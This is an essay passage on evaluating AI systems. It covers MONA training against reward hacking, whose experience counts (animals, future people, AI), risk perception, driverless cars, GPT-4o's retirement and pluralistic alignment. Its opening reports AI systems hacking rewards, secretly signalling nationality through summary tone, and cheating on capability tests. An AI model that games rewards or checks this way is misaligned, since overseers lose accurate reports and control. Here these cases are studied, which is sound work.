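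| Training | Did the intended task | Hacked the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, learned overseer (best run) | 11.9% | 0% |

The last row does not show that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer. Heath points out that a system has little opportunity to cheat at a task it rarely completes. He also trained the system for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. With more training, it might have learnt to do the task properly or to block the camera.

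DeepMind's own tests with imperfect overseers were more encouraging. When the researchers added random errors to the ideal overseer's approval, the system could still perform well without hacking if they let it look several steps ahead. But random errors are easier to cope with than a consistent bias, such as a preference for plans that sound impressive.

### Approval without seeing the results

MONA's overseer must judge a step before she knows how it turned out, because hacking can return if her approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues found this in one version of the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate model, which they did not train further, and approved the summary if that model made the "correct" decision. The system soon learnt to convey nationality to the other model through the tone of its summaries. Judging early has a drawback, though, since Liang and colleagues'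 shoppers gave much better ratings once they had learnt what they had bought.

Each method protects against a different kind of deception. Hindsight exposes a lie about a television. But in the loan task, the hack produced the good result, so a rater who judged by results would have approved of biased summaries.

MONA deals only with hacks that take several steps, so it does not prevent flattery, which takes one. The system still benefits from making the overseer believe that a bad step is a good one. In the treatment example, MONA would discourage exaggeration if the overseer disapproved of it, because later cures could not make up for her low score. But if she thought a little exaggeration was good for patients, MONA would train the system to exaggerate.

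The other drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its Move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to leading players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that a system trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move.

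How much a lower score matters depends on how far the developer can trust the measure. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a program that never plays Move 37 is a worse player. In the loan task, the designers never wanted the system to earn the points that MONA gave up.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, 17 months later, gives some reason to reconsider that advice. METR detected a great deal of the cheating but still could not say how capable the model was. However, METR's figures don't show how much of the cheating relied on several steps, and MONA would discourage only that kind.

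## Whose experience counts besides the user's?

A developer who trains a system on ratings or results also decides whose experiences those measures cover. Suppose a tourist asks an AI travel assistant for a traditional spectacle in Seville, and it books her a seat at a bullfight. She enjoys it and gives the assistant five stars, and the company that runs the assistant earns a commission. Neither the rating nor the sale reflects what the bull experienced.

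People can consider others besides themselves when they judge an assistant, just as a family court decides what is good for babies who cannot speak. The tourist might argue that only people can judge the assistant, since bulls can't answer surveys, but those people can still take the bull's experience into account. Someone can hold that only human beings evaluate anything and still value a bull or a forest for its own sake.

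Environmental philosophers distinguish the two claims that the tourist confuses. They call value anthropogenic if it comes from human beings' valuing things, and anthropocentric if things have it only by serving human interests. *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* (Rolston, 1994) illustrates the difference with the giant sequoias in Yosemite, which tourists value for their age and majesty rather than as timber. If the trees are valuable because tourists value them, their value is anthropogenic, but it isn't anthropocentric, because the tourists care about the trees and not just about what they get from them.

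Callicott argues in *Intrinsic Value in Nature* that nothing would be valuable if there were nobody to value it, but that nature has intrinsic value when someone values it as an end in itself. Rolston disagrees about who can value things. He includes animals, and thinks it absurd to say that nothing mattered to anyone until humans arrived. He gives the example of a mother bat who leaves her cave in total darkness, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour and finds her way back to nurse her pup.

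### Other people

A system can harm people even when every user prefers having it to not having it. Economists' standard measure of what a product is worth to someone takes other people's use of it as given. For a social media app, economists might ask a student how much money she would want in exchange for giving up her account while her classmates kept theirs. Her answer includes compensation for being left out, but she would be left out only because her classmates use the app.

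In an invented example, a student would want $40 to give up an app for a month, but would pay $15 for everyone at her college, herself included, to lose it. Compared with a world without the app, she is $15 worse off using it along with everyone else, and would be $55 worse off as the only one without it. She therefore keeps using it, and her benefit by the standard measure is the $40 difference. If 100 students feel as she does, the measured benefit is $4,000, even though the app leaves them $1,500 worse off in total.

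In experiments with college students who had real money at stake, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*) found that TikTok and Instagram both made students better off on the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use them. They call such a product a trap, because its active users would prefer it not to exist. The result shows that evaluators can ask people the wrong question, as they do when they ask for a five-star rating. It does not count against relying on human judgement, because all the evidence came from the students' own valuations.

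AI systems sometimes harm people who are never asked about their experience. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, with 806 American users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger over it. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order, described each one and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

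| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm, compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents in tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

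Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. But users' stated preferences did not match the preferences revealed by their behaviour. They said they only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the newest ones.

Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed ranked by what users said they wanted. They re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user according to that user's own answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. It also contained less hostility, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

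The ranking gave users what they wanted, but the people under attack had no say in it. Suppose 60 readers each gain 1 point of satisfaction from a cruel joke about five of their neighbours, and each neighbour loses 20 points when others start to avoid them. The readers' ratings total +60, but the total for everyone is 60 − 100 = −40. Collecting more ratings from readers would not reveal the neighbours' losses.

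The audit measured only what people felt straight after reading a tweet. Milli and colleagues note that studies of Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no lasting effect on political hostility, although those studies could not detect changes in what people choose to post. The pool of tweets was also small, and ranking by engagement had selected about half of it. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

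### People who do not exist yet

An evaluator can at least find and ask the neighbours, but she can't ask people who will be born in a hundred years. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that their answers might not help her even if she could. Even small acts can change who is conceived, so a large policy will have changed which people exist after a few generations.

Suppose a government can either conserve a region's water or use it up. If it conserves the water, 1,000 people will live there in two centuries, each with a well-being of 80. If it uses the water up, 1,000 different people will live there, each with a well-being of 50, which is still a life worth living. No one in the second group could complain that the policy had made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the other one. If surveyed, the members of either group could truthfully say they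 were glad the government chose as it did.

Most people still think it would be worse to use up the water. Parfit agreed, and proposed that when the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle compares the two outcomes without requiring that anyone be harmed. Some philosophers reject it because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. They must then either explain what is wrong with using up the water or accept that there is nothing wrong with it.

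Parfit's proposal does not apply when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. If using up the water led to 2,000 people with a well-being of 45, the total would be 90,000, compared with 80,000 under conservation, but the average would be 45 instead of 80. An evaluator who adds up well-being would favour the larger population. By the same reasoning, she would have to prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. An evaluator who uses the average avoids this conclusion, but would count the birth of a happy person as a loss whenever that person's well-being was below average.

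### Animals

Animals exist now, and we can observe what they seek and avoid, but they can't judge a policy. In 1789 Bentham wrote that what matters is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer developed this argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that the sufferer's species is no more a reason to discount it than the sufferer's race. Since many animals feel pain, their pain should count as much as an equal amount of human pain. Singer did not conclude that animals should have the same rights as people, because a pig, for example, has no interest in voting.

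Some critics think that counting nonhuman interests goes too far. The philosopher John Passmore, whom a colleague called a "human chauvinist", replied that he did not apologise for treating human interests as paramount (Lamb, 2018, *The Last Man*). He pointed out that pollution and the destruction of ecosystems injure other people, so ordinary morality already condemns them. Immanuel Kant likewise objected to cruelty to animals because he thought it made people crueller to one another, not because he thought we owed animals anything.

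Callicott replies to such arguments by imagining that Abraham Lincoln had urged slave owners to free their slaves because doing so would improve the owners' characters. The advice might have been sound, but it would have missed what was wrong with slavery. If an animal's pain matters to the animal, a defence based only on human character similarly misses what is wrong with hurting animals.

Rolston thinks Singer's argument covers too little because it includes only creatures that can feel. Singer wrote that nothing matters to a plant, so "there is nothing to be taken into account". Rolston answers that a tree repairs its wounds and resists death, and that what benefits it, such as sunshine, is valuable to it. A critic could reply that oil is good for an engine, and nobody thinks we owe engines anything. Rolston's best answer is that a tree builds and maintains itself, while what is good for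 an engine depends on what its owner wants it for.

The disagreement affects practical decisions. When wolves kill an elk, the elk suffers, but Rolston argues that the species benefits because the surviving elk are harder to catch. Someone who counts only feelings has reason to regret the death and to ask whether more elk would otherwise have starved. Rolston also counts the good of the species, which no elk experiences.

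Researchers have begun to test how AI systems treat animals when the user doesn't mention them. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models booking tools and travel requests. One request was for an "authentic Sevillano cultural spectacle", and the seven options included a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. Across 13 such scenarios, a model choosing at random would have avoided exploiting animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time, and two models did so only 19% of the time.

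These scores don't show that the models were indifferent to animals, because the researchers deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request. A model that tried to give users what they asked for would therefore score below chance. The researchers also decided which activities were harmful. When they told the models that the models were working for a travel company that cared about "people, animals, and places", their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently recognise the harm, but most did not act on it without the company's instructions.

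In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm to bring in corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took 2 more units. That was about 1% of a full tank in one game, and no tractor ever ran out. The researchers scored the models by counting dead animals, so nobody had to judge whether an answer sounded compassionate.

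The models killed between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals when their instructions said that the team would be scored partly on its morality, which the researchers left undefined. Five of the six models that reason before answering killed fewer than 6%. Without the sentence about morality, all six killed more than 84%. With that sentence still in place, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the rate from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

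All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. This suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property, since a boar can suffer as much as a pig. The animals were simulated, and a model may treat real ones differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model's behaviour may depend little on any settled concern for animals, because changing one sentence nearly reversed it.

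Other researchers score what models write. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), models called using animals for meat morally wrong 28% of the time, and using them for fur 49%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, had a language model grade answers to 26 questions on 13 aspects of compassion. They raised a small model's score to 77% by training it on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion with good results. Its advantage over ordinary training on questions and answers disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples about unrelated subjects.

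A model's behaviour in a task may be hard to predict from what it writes or from how it behaves in other tasks. Of the four models that took both the travel test and the farm test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at avoiding exploitation when booking trips and worst at sparing animals on the farm.

### AI systems

A bull's cries are good evidence of pain because its nervous system resembles ours and it has no reason to imitate us. An AI system's words are much weaker evidence of feeling, so we can't find out whether it has feelings just by asking. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model could produce a moving description of loneliness without feeling anything. Developers can also train a model to say that it is happy, or that it has no feelings, and either statement would then be better evidence of how the model was trained than of what it feels.

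Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could have experiences. Some think the right pattern of information processing would be enough, whatever carries it out, while others think experience requires a living body. If a system has no experiences, nothing can feel good or bad to it, so on Singer's view there is nothing to take into account. Rolston's argument about trees gives little support for counting such a system, because he relies on organisms growing and sustaining themselves.

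An evaluator who is unsure could weigh the possible harm by its probability. Say there is a 1% chance that models of a certain kind feel distress when users abuse them, and that a million abusive conversations would then contain a minute of distress each. The expected distress is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 minutes. That may justify a precaution with few drawbacks, such as letting a model end abusive conversations, but the calculation depends on the 1% figure, which nobody knows how to measure. The actual amount is either zero or a million minutes, because if one copy can feel distress, the others presumably can too.

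Counting AI experience would raise a further problem for anyone who adds up satisfaction. A company could design a model to enjoy its work and run ten million copies of it. If each copy counted as much as a person, their contentment could outweigh the complaints of a town of 50,000 whose water the company's data centre used, even though the company had created both the copies and their contentment. An evaluator could refuse to count satisfaction created to sway the result, but if the copies really felt it, she would need to explain why it mattered less than anyone else's.

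### The last person alive

An evaluator might overlook the experiences of future people, animals and perhaps some AI systems. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Richard Routley asked whether anything matters apart from experience. Environmental ethics was just emerging then, in opposition to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* calls traditional anthropocentrism. Routley imagined that the last man to survive the collapse of the world destroys every animal and plant he can before he dies, and we can suppose he does so painlessly.

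Routley used the example to challenge a principle he considered basic to Western ethics: people should be free to do what they wish as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man has no other people to harm, so the principle permits what he does. Routley thought that what the last man does is plainly wrong, and if so, the principle is false.

The last man case is also a problem for human-centred evaluation, because the only person concerned approves of the destruction and nobody will ever miss what he destroyed. If the world is still worse for the loss, an outcome can be bad without anyone perceiving it as bad.

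Routley's version doesn't isolate this point very well, because the man kills animals. Singer could object that the animals lose any pleasures they would have had, so their experience would explain the wrong. In 1974 the philosopher Stanley Benn suggested a case without animals. He thought that if all humans were doomed to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would also regret it if some great works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition.

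G. E. Moore had tried something similar in 1903. He compared two worlds that nobody could ever see, one of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a single heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. By 1912 he had changed his mind and thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling or consciousness. His change of mind suggests that the intuition is too uncertain to be strong evidence on its own, though it doesn't show that his first view was wrong. Another critic, Don Mannison, asked what Routley could say to people who did not share his reaction.

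Even people who share this intuition may be reacting to the man's wanton destructiveness rather than to the loss. The philosopher Roman Altshuler examines accounts that explain our response by human traits, such as virtues. Routley partly anticipated this with a second case, in which many last people with decent motives wipe out the wild animals and turn the forests into quarries and plantations to meet their reasonable needs. If that still seems wrong, malice can't be the explanation, although a lack of humility might be.

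If lightning burns down the forest a day after the last person dies, nobody has acted badly. Someone who still thinks the world is worse without the forest must value the forest itself. If they don't think so, their objection to the last man was probably about his character.

A defender of human-centred value can accept that the burnt world is worse and still claim that value comes from people. Robert Elliot argued in 1978 that a thing has value only if somebody values it at some time, but that this need not be the time at which it has value. In his example, Routley wants stands of mountain ash to be growing in 2078, so the trees can be valuable in 2078 even if nobody is alive to see them. This resembles the view that a person's desire can be fulfilled without their ever finding out. On Elliot's account, the forest's value is anthropogenic but not anthropocentric, and the last man acts wrongly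 by the judgement of everyone who ever cared about forests.

The reply is open to objection because it makes the forest's value depend on what people happen to care about. Routley objected that the survival of the blue whale should not depend on what humans know or "what they see on television". If everyone who ever lived had preferred quarries, Elliot's account would give no reason to regret the forest's loss. A defender could appeal instead to the values people would hold if they were well informed, or judge even that imaginary world by the values we hold now. But if she says that people who preferred quarries would be missing something about forests, she is treating human judgement as evidence of a value that exists independently of it.

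Which of them is right may seldom matter in practice. The philosopher Bryan Norton argues that human interests justify the same environmental policies as intrinsic value would, if we count the interests of future generations and include beauty, scientific interest and moral inspiration. Callicott doubts that this covers every case. He describes the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized fish that lives in a desert pool in the United States. It will never feed anyone, and the biosphere would work just as well without it. When farmers threatened it by pumping groundwater, the biologist Edwin Pister and his allies took the case to the Supreme Court and won.

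Colleagues often asked Pister what good the fish was. For years he tried to answer by naming its possible uses, and then he began to reply, "What good are you?" People who heard this could see that they did not think their own value lay only in their usefulness. The reply doesn't prove that a fish has the same kind of value, but it challenges the assumption that people need a reason to destroy something only if it is useful to them. If the pupfish has value of its own, the farmers have to justify draining its pool. They might still succeed, for instance if a town would otherwise go without water.

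## Who should decide when people's feelings and the measurements disagree?

Even if the farmers and biologists at Devil's Hole had agreed on exactly how far pumping would lower the pool and how many pupfish would die, they could still have disagreed about whether to pump, so somebody needed the authority to decide. Similarly, an engineer who proves that a machine is safe hasn't shown that she may impose it on people who fear it. Their fear doesn't automatically entitle them to stop everyone else from using it, either.

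### Acceptable risk

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had already used trial, error and correction to find acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. An analyst could therefore use the risks people already live with to infer how much risk they accept. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits in money. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from ones they don't, such as living near a power station. He also thought that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

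This applies the idea of revealed preference to a whole society, and it assumes that people had a real choice. A miner who takes the only job in his valley hasn't shown that he finds the dust in the mine acceptable.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues instead asked 76 people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and reported the results in 1978. The participants were recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They thought most of the current risks were too high, and saw little relation between how risky something was and how much good it did. They would accept more risk from things they considered more beneficial. They agreed with Starr that benefits can justify risks, but they did not think society had got the balance right.

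Seventy-six civic-minded volunteers can't represent a country, and they could ask for safer cars without having to pay for them. But Paul Slovic, one of the researchers, later found a pattern in such answers. People rate a risk as higher if they dread it, can't control it or think it could cause a catastrophe, or if it is new or poorly understood. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members also guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They meant more by "risk" than the number of deaths, which was roughly what the experts meant, so their ranking wasn't simply a mistake about the death toll.

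### Fear as a mistake, a value and a cost

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give expert agencies and cost-benefit analysis a large role in policy, under democratic control, because he thinks fear often misdirects it. People judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, and once they are frightened they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result.

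In 2006 Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, replied with Slovic and others that people's fears express their views of a good society. Someone who distrusts big business tends to find nuclear power dangerous, while someone who prizes free enterprise tends to find it safe. Experts who correct such fears as errors may be overruling citizens' values without admitting it. Sunstein answered that many of these beliefs are ordinary errors that people pick up from others who share their outlook.

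Both could be right about different people. If a woman opposes driverless taxis because she thinks they crash more than human drivers, crash records can help show whether she's right. If she opposes them because she doesn't want a company's software deciding whom to brake for, a better safety record won't change her mind. An official could ask whether she would still object if the taxis never crashed. Her answer would help separate her belief about crashes from her values, though Kahan's research suggests her values may also affect which crash records she believes.

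A groundless fear still feels bad, so a consequentialist has reason to count it. Sunstein agrees that fear is a real harm, although he would first try to reduce it with information. In a hypothetical town, driverless taxis prevent 10 injuries a year but make 30,000 residents nervous. The council considers preventing one injury as valuable as sparing people 1,000 hours of anxiety, so the safety benefit is worth 10,000 hours. The taxis are therefore worth having if each nervous resident worries for 15 minutes a year (7,500 hours in total), but not if each worries for half an hour (15,000 hours).

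Adding up fear in this way gives opponents of the taxis a reason to frighten people. It also ignores whether the council should respect a particular fear. Some residents might be just as anxious about a family of another religion moving in, and few people would let the council count that anxiety against the family. The council therefore needs a principle for deciding which fears count, and it can't get one by measuring them.

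### Driverless cars

A passenger in a driverless taxi can't take the wheel, and the technology is new to most people. Slovic found that lack of control and unfamiliarity both tend to increase fear. In January 2025, AAA, an American motoring association, interviewed more than 1,000 US drivers and found that 61% were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). Only 13% would trust one, up from 9% (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

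Some of this reluctance may come from overconfidence. In an earlier AAA survey, reported by Fortune (2018), 73% of drivers considered themselves better than average. At most half can be better than the middle driver, so many overestimate the skill they would be giving up. But a careful driver who never drinks may be right that an average including drunk drivers is a poor guide to her own risk.

The most recent independent comparison covers Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Two of the three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which supported the study. Waymo itself publishes more recent figures.

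| | IIHS study | Waymo's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, to December 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes that people would report to the police | 68% fewer | Not among its main results |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Not compared separately | 95% fewer |

Teoh and colleagues first had to make the crash records comparable, because US regulators required driverless car companies to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from the companies' reports, then asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each of the remaining 736. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, including 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared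 with 4.06 for human drivers.

This step relied on human judgement, but a different judgement would be unlikely to have reversed the result. Counting only the 25 definite cases would make Waymo's crash rate 88% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower. The mix of cities doesn't explain the gap either. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at their usual crash rates, they would have had about 192 crashes, three times as many as Waymo.

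The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the study. It also leaves out other companies, because they don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. Waymo supplied its own mileage. In Austin, where it had driven only about half a million miles, its crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

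Almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that in its own figures, crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same drop as for crashes with injuries. Those figures exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. The human drivers whom Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, there would be only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

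If driverless taxis are cheap, they could also add to traffic. Based on Waymo's injury figures, injuries would increase only if each mile people now drive were replaced by more than five driverless miles. That seems unlikely, though the calculation assumes extra traffic wouldn't make each mile more dangerous.

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less in these places is therefore strong, but the drivers AAA surveyed hadn't necessarily rejected it. They answered 18 months before the IIHS study appeared, and most had probably never ridden in a Waymo. AAA also asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and two notorious crashes involved other companies' cars. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

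In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complained that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. But people can have good reasons for a stricter standard. A software fault may affect the whole fleet, and a company profits from a risk it imposes on pedestrians who never agreed to it. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than human drivers have "does not mean" a driverless service is safe. Waymo also says its crash figures are not meant to establish what is safe enough, which it decides by a separate internal process.

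Somebody must set that standard, but it need not be the same person for every decision. A passenger who is afraid of a driverless taxi can take one with a driver, but a cyclist can't choose which cars pass her. Allowing driverless cars on her street therefore requires some public authority. Banning them does too, because a ban leaves her among human drivers, who crash more often.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

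In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the main model in ChatGPT. Many users who preferred GPT-4o protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying users.

Users objected to losing GPT-4o for several reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27%. In a comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user who had thought of the model as a close friend wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Users also objected to having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

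OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a simpler product that would adjust its thinking time automatically, so people would no longer have to pick from a list of models. The company also said that GPT-5 flattered users less, after it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that April because of excessive flattery. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted after the protests that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

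In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. Developers who had built products on GPT-4o also lost access that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

The 0.1% is a revealed preference, but a poor measure of how much people valued the model. Only paying users could still select it, so most of the people who didn't choose it couldn't have. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% would also be 100,000 people, and a count of users doesn't show how much each of them lost. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the protest movement by subject, and nearly 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. However many people wrote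 them, the posts overrepresent dissatisfied users, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to join the protest.

Users had called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the claim that these models had lost their empathy and concluded that they had not. It describes the protest as a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of what the models could do. If the paper is right, users misjudged the cause of their loss, but they still felt it. Users who had lost working methods had a reasonable complaint whether or not the models were empathetic.

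Some people treat users' attachment to a model as a reason to remove it. One researcher warned that a model attuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. A developer can't take users' devotion as proof that the model is good for them. But if the developer treats every protest as a symptom of dependence, users have no way to show that it has made a mistake.

### Mill and paternalism

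In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." One of his reasons was that an ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares more about how his life turns out. He therefore thought officials would often interfere wrongly.

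That argument rests on evidence, so evidence can weaken it. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook flattery for objectivity. Mill himself didn't apply the principle to children, and he thought uneducated people were poor judges of education. But he also had reasons that don't depend on people judging well. He thought a person's own way of arranging his life is best partly because it is his own, and that people develop their abilities by making choices.

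Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the man knows the danger and harm isn't certain, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Philosophers now call this view soft paternalism, which protects people from choices they don't understand or haven't made freely. Hard paternalism overrides even informed choices.

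The philosopher Sarah Conly defends many forms of hard paternalism. She argues that we all reason badly in predictable ways, and that a rule that stops us from defeating our own aims respects what we want. Seat belt laws fit her argument well because nearly everyone who forgets a belt wants to survive. A rule against companion chatbots fits it less well because some users may value the companionship for its own sake. If the rule were based on the average user, it would take that companionship from a housebound man with few alternatives.

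Critics add that the people making the rules also reason badly and may have interests of their own. A company earns money if users stay attached to a chatbot and saves money if it retires an expensive one, so neither keeping a chatbot nor retiring it is reliable evidence that the company cares about what is good for users.

Whether removing GPT-4o was paternalistic depends on the reason. If OpenAI removed it to protect people from flattery or dependence, it was overriding their judgement for their own good. Removing it to avoid maintaining an old product would not be paternalistic, though it could still be unfair to users. Before the final retirement, OpenAI had taken a milder approach by making GPT-5 the default and letting paying users switch back. Thaler and Sunstein call such arrangements nudges. This one respected those users' choice but required OpenAI to keep running a model it wanted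 to retire. Under Mill's principle, governments and neighbours should not interfere with a person's choices, but that doesn't give the person a right to make a company keep supplying what they chose.

### Procedures and results

Mill's principle also doesn't settle what to do about driverless cars, because they affect people besides their passengers. Instrumentalists hold that a way of making such decisions is legitimate because of its results. Richard Arneson, a philosopher who defends this view, argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people. He thinks we should have democracy if and only if it leads to better results than the alternatives, and that it generally does.

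An instrumentalist can defend voting even when individual voters often make mistakes. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of choosing the better policy and vote independently, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Fear can also make votes less independent. A single video of a crash may mislead thousands of voters in the same direction, and adding more voters then doesn't help.

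Proceduralists hold that a decision is legitimate because of how people made it. In the simplest version, a fair vote is enough because it gives everyone an equal say. David Estlund objects that flipping a coin would also treat everyone equally. He thinks a legitimate procedure must also tend to make better decisions than chance, but it doesn't have to be the best available. To an expert who claims the right to rule because she knows more, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His reason is that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

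If a town votes 55% to 45% to ban driverless taxis, and the ban leads to five more injuries a year, Arneson would ask whether another procedure would have produced better results overall, including effects on future decisions. If so, he sees no reason apart from results to prefer the vote. Estlund could hold that the ban is a mistake but still has authority, much as an honest jury's mistaken verdict does. On that view, residents could campaign to reverse the ban but shouldn't ignore it.

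Estlund explains better than Arneson why an engineer can't put the taxis on the road and justify it afterwards with her crash figures. But his view doesn't help OpenAI or its users much, because neither a company's internal decision nor a hashtag gives everyone affected an equal say. Someone also has to measure results to tell whether a procedure does better than chance, which brings back disputes over what to measure.

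### Pluralist and negotiated AI

Developers face the question of who should decide whenever they choose how a model should answer people who disagree. One approach is to train the model on the average of many people's preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that developers often present this approach as democratic even though it obscures legitimate differences between groups.

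Taylor Sorensen and colleagues propose three alternatives in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose 60% of a town's residents oppose driverless taxis, 30% support them and 10% are unsure, and people ask a chatbot whether the town should allow the taxis.

| Kind of pluralism | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the range of reasonable answers in one reply |
| Steerable | Answers from a particular perspective when asked to |
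| Distributional | Opposes the taxis in about 60% of its replies, supports them in 30% and is unsure in 10% |

"Overton" refers to the Overton window, the range of views people consider acceptable in public debate. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard alignment training can make models match the spread of opinion less well. That fits the café example, in which training magnified raters' slight preference for flattery.

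Developers must also choose whose opinions the model should reflect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate decision, and distinguishes whole populations, countries or regions, and smaller groups. Calling a model pluralist doesn't specify which group it reflects. A chatbot that matched American drivers in general and one that matched people who ride in the taxis every week could both be called pluralist, but the first might express fear of the taxis far more often.

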